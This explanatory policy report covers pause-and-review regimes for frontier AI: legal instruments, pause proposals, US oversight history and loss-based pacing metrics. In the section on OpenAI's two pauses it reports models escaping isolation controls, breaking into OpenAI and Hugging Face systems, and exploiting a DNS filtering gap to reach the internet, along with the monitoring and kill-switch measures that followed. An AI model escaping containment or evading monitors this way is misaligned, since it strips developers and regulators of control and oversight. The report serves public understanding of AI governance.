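# Pause-and-review regimes for frontier AI, and what makes governments keep or abandon them

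## What is a pause-and-review regime?

A pause-and-review regime is a set of rules under which the developer of a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) model holds it back until someone has examined it. The examiner can be a government laboratory, an intelligence agency or a private auditor, and the rules can be binding or voluntary. Other industries have worked like this for decades. An American drug company, for example, cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence for it. The idea is recent in AI, where the US government moved towards oversight of the most capable models in 2023, away from it in 2025, and back in 2026.

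An AI model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that anyone who has the weights and the model's architecture has the whole working model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet can switch the model off later. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies, so a review is of little use unless it comes before release.

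A pause-and-review regime combines a pause with pre-release review by holding a model back until it has been reviewed. A pause is a temporary stop to training, internal use or release, with or without a fixed end. In a pre-release review, government or an outside party examines a finished model before the public can use it. Either can happen without the other, as when a company pauses while its own engineers fix a problem, or a reviewer examines a model without delaying it.

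Licensing is a legal requirement to get permission before building or releasing a model. Mark and Scher (2025) call it approval regulation in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how such rules would fare in American courts. They consider three points at which a government could withhold permission: before the developer trains the model, before it publishes the weights, and before it sells access through its servers.

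### Three families

The broadest kind of regime is a general halt to development. It applies to every developer above some threshold, whatever their models can do, because its supporters think the field is moving too fast for anyone to make it safe. A halt may last for a set number of months or until some condition is met, and someone has to check that no one is training models in secret.

The second family lets development continue but requires a review of each model before release. Mark and Scher take their precedents from three American regulators. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and then, separately, its manufacture. The FDA reviews a drug at several stages, from preclinical research through clinical trials to monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires separate permissions to build a reactor and to run it. Applied to AI, the nuclear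 approach would require one review before training and another before release. Most of the reviews that governments have set up for AI take place only before release.

The third family is a standing power to stop a model that officials judge dangerous. Developers don't wait in line for approval, and most models are never reviewed. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used a power of this sort against Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ordering it to deny all foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models for all users. Senate negotiators have since sought to put a power to block unsafe models into law, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would also override state AI laws (preemption). A stopping power burdens companies little in ordinary times, but it may be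 used only after the harm has begun, and it does almost nothing against an open-weight model already in circulation.

A government can run two pause-and-review regimes at once. The United States did so in June 2026, when the order to Anthropic came ten days after the president signed a voluntary review scheme.

### Six choices and one invented model

Six choices define any regime: what triggers a pause, who decides, how long the review can last, what test the model must pass, how the pause ends, and what happens to a company that refuses. An invented case shows how much each choice matters.

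Suppose a company has finished an AI model called Heron. Under one possible pause-and-review regime, any model that can complete more than 50 of 100 practice break-ins to computer networks must undergo a 30-day review by a government laboratory before release. Heron completes 62, so it must be reviewed. To pass, it must refuse at least 95 of every 100 requests for help with a real attack. If the laboratory has not objected in writing by day 30, the company may release the model. A company that skips the review pays a heavy fine.

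Heron enters review on 1 March. On day 12 the testers find a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round the model's safeguards, and the refusal rate drops to 70%. The company sends a repaired version on day 24, the laboratory measures a refusal rate of 96% on day 29, and Heron leaves review on 31 March.

Whether a model is reviewed depends on what triggers the review. If the trigger were the computing power used in training, and Heron fell just under the threshold, it would have gone on sale on 1 March with the jailbreak unfixed. A trigger based on ability would catch Heron, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it must be reviewed. Executive Order 14409, the basis of the 2026 US scheme, handles this by letting developers ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026).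 The order's trigger is hacking ability alone, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen.

The choice of who decides affects what the developer learns. Under Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, determines which models the order covers, using a classified benchmark. Such an agency knows a great deal about hacking, but it works in secret. If it told Heron's developer only that the model had failed, the developer would have to guess at the repair on day 24. A private auditor paid by the developer would explain every result, but would have a reason to be lenient.

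With a ten-day review, Heron is released on 11 March, two days before the testers would have found the jailbreak. With a ninety-day review, they find it, but the release slips to 30 May. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that the drafters of the 2026 order cut the review window from ninety days to thirty after industry representatives argued that the longer one would slow releases. When the review period starts and ends also matters. The order's thirty days run up to the model's release to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and the public may get it later. If every repaired version restarted the count, Heron would have to wait until 24 April, and its developer would have a reason to put off fixing small faults until the review was over.

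Heron passed a test of its safeguards. If the laboratory had instead tested what the model could do with the safeguards removed, the repair would not have helped, because Heron could still complete 62 break-ins on the last day. The company would have had to retrain it or sell it only to vetted customers. The stricter test makes more sense for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the safeguards. A lax regime may only require the company to hand over the model and answer questions. Order 14409 sets no pass mark. The detailed framework might set one, but the White House had not published it by September 2026, a month after finalizing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

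How the hold ends matters when the laboratory falls behind. If it has run only half its tests by day 30, Heron is released under the rule above, because no response counts as consent. If the rule required a signed approval instead, Heron would remain on hold, and the thirty-day review would become a pause with no end date. The June directive against Anthropic worked the second way, with the restriction staying in place until Commerce chose to lift it.

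Without the fine, Heron's developer can ignore the whole procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists refusal by major developers as one possible gap in the 2026 scheme, along with narrow criteria and too short a review. Yet a company may not feel free to refuse a government that is also its customer and can restrict its exports. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether officials might use the voluntary review to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. If companies cannot in practice refuse a formally voluntary review, it is called de facto licensing.

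### The legal instruments, and who can undo them

A government has to put these choices into some legal form, and the form largely settles who can cancel them.

An executive order is a US president's written instruction, usually to federal agencies. It has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). The president who signed it, or any later president, can revoke it alone. Courts can review it, and Congress can nullify an order that rests on delegated power. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives an example of repeated reversals. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and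 Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009, each within about a month of taking office.

An agency rule takes longer to make and remove. The agency generally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and answer the significant ones. Bowers and Sheffner (2021), in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, explain that repeal generally requires the same steps. The agency must also give good reasons for the change and address any earlier factual findings that conflict with it, and a court can throw out a repeal that doesn't meet these requirements. Congress can overturn a rule by ordinary legislation or by a fast-track procedure, or leave it in place but forbid the agency to spend money on it.

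An export-control directive is a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access to a technology. The directive Anthropic received was an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip equipment selling to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those inside the United States. The letter's legal basis is doubtful because someone who types a question and reads the reply never receives the model's weights. The Harvard Law Review essay finds it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as a release of the technology, and a lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

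Commerce can withdraw such a directive as easily as it issues one. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that it withdrew this one after 18 days, in a letter of 30 June. Neither letter needed public notice or comment, because the U.S. Code exempts export-control functions from the ordinary law of administrative procedure. The exemption also covers export-control rules, which probably helps explain how Commerce could drop the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule within four months of the change of president in 2025. That rule would have put model weights under export control.

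Contracts bind only those who sign them. The US government's testing agreements with AI developers are a loose form of contract. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who calls the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda of understanding. The parties can rewrite them, and did so after the 2025 change of administration. Purchasing contracts have more force, as long as the company wants the government's business, because an agency can make safety testing a condition of sale. Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, points out that the government is already a major buyer of AI, which gives it leverage over these companies that it never had over consumer internet firms in the privacy debates of the 2010s.

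A statute is an act of Congress. Undoing it takes another act, normally with the president's signature, or a court ruling that it is unconstitutional. A hostile administration therefore cannot quickly repeal a statute on its own, though it can enforce it half-heartedly. Mark and Scher conclude that licensing AI models would require a statute, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it claims a power of great economic and political importance. Statutes are slow to pass, and Liu warns that a law on AI can be out of date before it leaves committee.

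### CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has done much of the testing. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the name and, as MeriTalk reported, promised that standards would no longer limit innovators. The name has since changed again, and the center's current NIST page is titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The text below uses CAISI.

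CAISI tests models before and after release under its agreements with developers. By 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what the models can do when safeguards don't limit them. The agreements give CAISI access to models and a way to give advice, but no veto. Under Order 14409, its parent agency is only one of the bodies that the lead departments consult.

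It is also small, and in November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The same Associated Press story, carried in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), reported that the center's staff were informally answering to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence.

### Wise, or lasting?

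Whether a regime is wise and whether it will last are separate questions, though people who argue about AI policy often conflate them. Whether it is wise depends on how dangerous the models are, how much of the danger thirty days of testing would catch, and what is lost by waiting. Someone could conclude that review is wise and still expect the next president to revoke it. A review that catches very little might survive for decades because the large companies are used to it and it keeps smaller rivals out. Whether a regime lasts depends more on the legal instrument, who gains from the arrangement, and how long the public and politicians keep caring about the danger that prompted it. The rest of this report is mainly about whether regimes last.

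## Which pauses have been proposed for frontier AI, and which have happened?

No government has yet halted frontier model training across the industry. The best-documented training pauses were OpenAI's own, in August and September 2026, and neither lasted much more than two weeks. The proposals go much further than these pauses. In 2023 they came mostly from people outside the leading laboratories, but by September 2026 the heads of those laboratories were making them.

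### The 2023 letter and the companies' promises

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable by outsiders, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. No major laboratory stopped. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, started his own AI company that year.

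Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thinks the letter's proposed pause made little sense at the time (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He says the question was always what anyone would do with the extra months. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He no longer thinks this objection to the letter's timing applies.

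The companies preferred conditional promises. In September 2023, Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as the first of its kind. At a summit in Seoul the next year, 16 companies signed safety commitments. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy discusses these as part of an "if-then" approach, in which a company must have certain safeguards if its model crosses a danger threshold. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must have safeguards even during development. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership can overrule it.

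A company that keeps a promise to pause while its rivals carry on will fall behind. To avoid this, Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* (2023) that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer should pause and tell the others, who would then pause related work too. Nobody set up such a scheme. According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2026 that a slowdown was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would press on if democracies held back. The next month, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

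### June and July 2026

By June, Anthropic was asking for a pause that would also bind its competitors. In an article on AI systems that help build their successors, it wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Reece (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, quotes this line with some suspicion, because a company with billions in revenue would benefit if its competitors paused. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic loosely modelled its proposal on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles and gave few specifics. Anthropic did require that all the leading laboratories take part and that each have a credible way to show it had slowed.

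Anthropic, which used arms control as its model, conceded that AI training is "far easier to conceal than missile silos". A commentary from the National University of Singapore adds that the company never specified the conditions for resuming work. Without such conditions, a pause only defers the problem. The commentary also points out that arms control worked by managing the deployment of weapons while physics research continued.

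Amodei's own proposal that month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, was much more concrete, and it was for licensing. He compares frontier models to airliners. An outside tester would examine any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, checking for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release, but only over those dangers and with protections against political favouritism. Anthropic published draft legislation to this effect and said it would spend substantial money supporting it.

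These proposals leave some of the six design choices open. The four below are specific enough to compare.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Length | Test | How it ends | If a company refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 letter | Training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Developers, then governments | At least six months | None for individual models | Left open | Government moratorium |
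| OpenAI's framework | Model reaches "High" or "Critical" | OpenAI's leadership | Open | Safeguards reduce the risk enough | Leadership accepts the safeguards | No outside penalty |
| Alaga and Schuett | Any developer's model fails a danger test | Developers, an auditor or a regulator | Open | Agreed safety thresholds | Thresholds met | From bad publicity to legal penalties |
| Amodei's June essay | Computing power used in training | Government, advised by outside testers | Open | No unacceptable risk in four areas | Government allows release | Release blocked or reversed |

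On 28 July employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signers, among them Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it did not ask for a pause. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the safety researcher Daniel Eth, who compared pausing to braking a car, and pacing to leaving the brakes connected and not bolting on a rocket engine that nobody can switch off.

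The signers went to Washington because they were in what Axios called a prisoner's dilemma (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Each laboratory does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. A week later the New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer endorsed the statement and went further than its signers, calling for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). Outside the companies, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has proposed its own slowdown, called Plan A.

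### The September essay

Amodei reversed his January position in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development markedly since about the start of the summer, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He thought one or two extra years would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used them well.

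His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators employee-like access, so they can check its training methods and safety practices as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, since some coordination between competitors is legally difficult. Third, democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He says explicitly that training would not halt.

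Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay that day. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, in a reply reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Musk's endorsement was three words long. President Trump rejected the position two days later, and Grech (2026) remarks in *Dario Is Right* that neither Musk nor Altman had defended it in public since.

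The first step did go ahead. On 16 November OpenAI announced a pilot with four outside groups, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them was METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and had already carried out an assessment inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much the terms of access affect what an outside group can publish. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

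Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, thinks the comparison fails. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can punish the bank, whereas METR has no such backing. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Amodei seems to accept at least part of this criticism, because his November sequel is largely about legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the sequel's five principles, which include compulsory testing, embedded evaluators and a "speed limit" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

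### OpenAI's two pauses

The July incident began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI also concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be "Critical" for hacking. Under the company's framework, Astra therefore needed adequate safeguards during development.

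OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while staff experimented at a smaller scale. Many other jobs involving Astra also had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure systems.

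OpenAI also wrote new monitoring rules. Detectors now examine a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If an alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the "Critical" rating, the company's first for any model.

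The second pause followed a smaller escape. On 20 September an agent was practising web searches in training, using a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of the system that translates website names into addresses, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI had argued that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would notice if it did. The company admitted that the first claim was wrong in a report quoted by IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers had it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today). The kill switch did not work, judging by the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

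OpenAI permanently stopped that training run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences with new attacks to look for further gaps. The pause ended on 1 October. ChatGPT and the company's other public services ran throughout. Beijing Business Today also reported that Anthropic, which had found escapes of its own, moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

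OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the resulting rules. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and a central system can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

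So the if-then promises led to pauses, at least at OpenAI in 2026. But both times OpenAI picked the trigger, set the test and decided when it had passed, and no outsider could have made it wait longer.

### How to measure a slowdown

A company that promises to slow down needs some number that others can watch. On 22 November Pachocki published a candidate, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first and longest-established stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token. Its loss over N tokens is

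$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where p_i is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives the right token a probability of one quarter every time has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. If it improves to one half, the loss falls to about 0.69. Researchers often quote the perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power L. In these two cases it is 4 and 2, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens and then between two.

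Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone. The milestone provides a condition for resuming work, which critics had said Anthropic's June call lacked.

Anthropic responded on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's own loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but identified three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A laboratory can change its measured loss by altering its training recipe or the format of the evaluation. A cap on loss would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to improve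 a model. In addition, each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their heights.

The first drawback is that a model with lower loss is not always more capable, as figures reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) show. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index of general capability, while o1, which had far more reinforcement learning, scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss, about 0.876, but scores 137. A regulator judging models by loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o1.

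Anthropic's index adapts one from the research group Epoch AI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short online guide, explains the method, which is borrowed from school exam design. A statistical model places every AI model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty on one scale, so two models can be compared even if they have not been tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The acceleration began roughly when laboratories turned to reinforcement learning, and loss would have been a poor guide to it.

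Kaplan would therefore combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. None of these is easy to measure. In METR's latest survey, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Computing power, the trigger in Amodei's June proposal, is easier to count, but a threshold based on it can miss frontier models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a threshold at that level would have missed them.

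### The case against pausing

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. A week later, in March 2026, the policy writer Anton Leicht tried to persuade readers who already fear a catastrophe that they should still oppose a pause, in *Press Play To Continue*.

He starts from the view that the world has been lucky in how AI has developed so far. Progress depends on huge, visible data centres, which limits its speed and lets governments track it. Several private companies share the lead, and democracies control most of the supply chain. If a pause broke up this arrangement, whatever replaced it might be worse in all these respects.

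Leicht's other arguments are political. He says a pause appeals to the left and right edges of Congress for many reasons, including jobs, energy use and dislike of big technology companies. He argues that people worried about catastrophe are among the weakest members of that coalition, so it will drop the provisions they care about when it has to compromise. He expects the coalition to take a quick domestic win before an election and put off the international treaty. He considers this the worst outcome, because money, chips and talent would move abroad and development would resume beyond the reach of American law. Even one country staying out of a treaty would be enough for this to happen.

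*Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a section-by-section reply to the essay on LessWrong, points out that the argument from luck tacitly assumes that pausing amounts to drawing a new future at random from a fixed set. This looks like a weak point, because a six-month halt would leave the same companies, chip factories and governments in place, though a ten-year halt might not. A commenter there adds that the Sanders bill already bans exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable safety laws, the kind of provision Leicht expected to disappear. Leicht had discussed the ban and answered that supply chains move over time and that other countries could pool the chips they already have.

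Events since March have counted against one of his predictions. He wrote that the pause movement had no moderate counterpart that could benefit from it, because centrist Democrats were rejecting the whole premise. "Pacing" has since become something like that counterpart, with support from laboratory chiefs and from Gottheimer, a moderate. The protesters deserve little of the credit, though, because Amodei changed his mind in response to faster progress and the Hugging Face break-in.

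The objection about treaties has held up better. Anthropic says that a country or company that quietly continued while others paused could take the lead, and Amodei leaves global coordination to the last of his three steps. Leicht's and Amodei's proposals also overlap more than their titles suggest. Leicht's plan begins with transparency rules and then builds a closely supervised market for independent assessment, similar to Amodei's evaluators. Leicht would wait for the assessors' findings before restricting anything, whereas Amodei wants companies to slow down during the assessment.

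## How did governments turn towards AI oversight in 2023 and away from it in 2025?

No government imposed the moratorium proposed in the pause letter of March 2023. The US and British governments took milder measures, most of them within four days that autumn. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, and the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

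### The order and the summit

*Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 separate actions for over 50 federal bodies in Biden's order. Only a few paragraphs dealt directly with frontier models. They gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security. Companies had to describe their training plans, state who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and report the results of red-team tests, which are deliberate attempts to make a model do harm. Until NIST had written guidance on such tests, companies were to report whatever testing they had done on four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual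 events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

Until Commerce chose another trigger, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to the text in the Federal Register (2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them, starting at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running flat out, would take this long to train a model to the general threshold:

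$$\frac{10^{26}\ \text{operations}}{10^{20}\ \text{operations per second}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 11.6\ \text{days}$$

Real clusters run well below their maximum, so a few weeks is more realistic. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of the threshold, so the duty would mostly have applied to later models.

The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Only the president's order applied those powers to AI, so the next president could stop applying them. Commerce could demand reports, but nothing in the reporting paragraphs let it delay a release, so the order fell well short of a pause-and-review regime. Companies had to report their test results "on an ongoing basis", with no deadline tied to release. Some later accounts make the order sound stricter. Platformer's *The Trump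 administration's AI doomer moment*, for example, says it told companies to test their models and share the results with the government before release.

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned that frontier models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but promised little beyond research, cooperation and another meeting. On the summit's second day, ten countries and the EU, without China, went further. They agreed with the leading developers that frontier models should be tested for dangerous capabilities before and after deployment, and that governments had a growing role in making sure outsiders tested them. The statement recording this agreement, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), also announced Britain's AI Safety Institute, which was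 to be ready in time for the models due in 2024.

The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute that week and placed it inside NIST. Officials presented the institute as a product of Biden's order, but the paragraphs that gave NIST its safety work called for guidelines, benchmarks and testing environments and did not mention an institute. Revoking the order in 2025 therefore did not abolish the institute.

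On 29 August 2024 the institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* adds that the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The agreements were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, so the US government's new standing arrangement for pre-release review depended entirely on the companies' consent.

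### California's veto

A month later Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a state bill that would have put binding duties on frontier developers. It covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Biden's order used the same computing threshold. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. They would also have needed a way to switch off any model under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The State Assembly had passed the bill 49 to 15. Elon Musk supported it and Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, opposed it, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation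 bill for over-breadth* (2024).

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the bill's use of cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He argued that these criteria would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and would give the public "a false sense of security". They would also apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it for something risky.

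The first objection has held up fairly well, because Anthropic has since disclosed that some of its frontier models took less computing power to train than the bill's threshold. But this is an argument for a better trigger, and Newsom was plainly concerned about the industry too. Near the start of his message, he points out that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Eight Democratic members of Congress had written to him about possible damage to the state's "innovation economy", according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Large parts of the industry fought the bill. Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain.

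Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that it might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He also pointed to the guidance on national security risks that the federal AI Safety Institute was writing. Within four months, President Trump had revoked the executive order that Biden's officials credited with creating the institute. In September 2025, Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

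### From the revocation to the Action Plan

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the 2024 Republican platform had promised. It was item 59 of 78 in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), whose opening section covers diversity programmes, the border and climate policy but does not mention AI. Unlike an agency repealing a rule, Trump did not have to give reasons.

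Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The new order (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, then suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. It also gave them 180 days to write an action plan. It imposed no reporting or testing requirements on developers.

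Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy abroad on 11 February, at the third international AI summit, in Paris. He opened by saying "I'm not here to talk about AI safety", according to CyberScoop (2025), and said he had come to talk about AI opportunity. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and suggested that companies asking for rules might want to hold back their competitors. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a sympathetic commentary, also records his remark that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's statement, according to *'Deregulatory flavor'* (Stancy, 2025).

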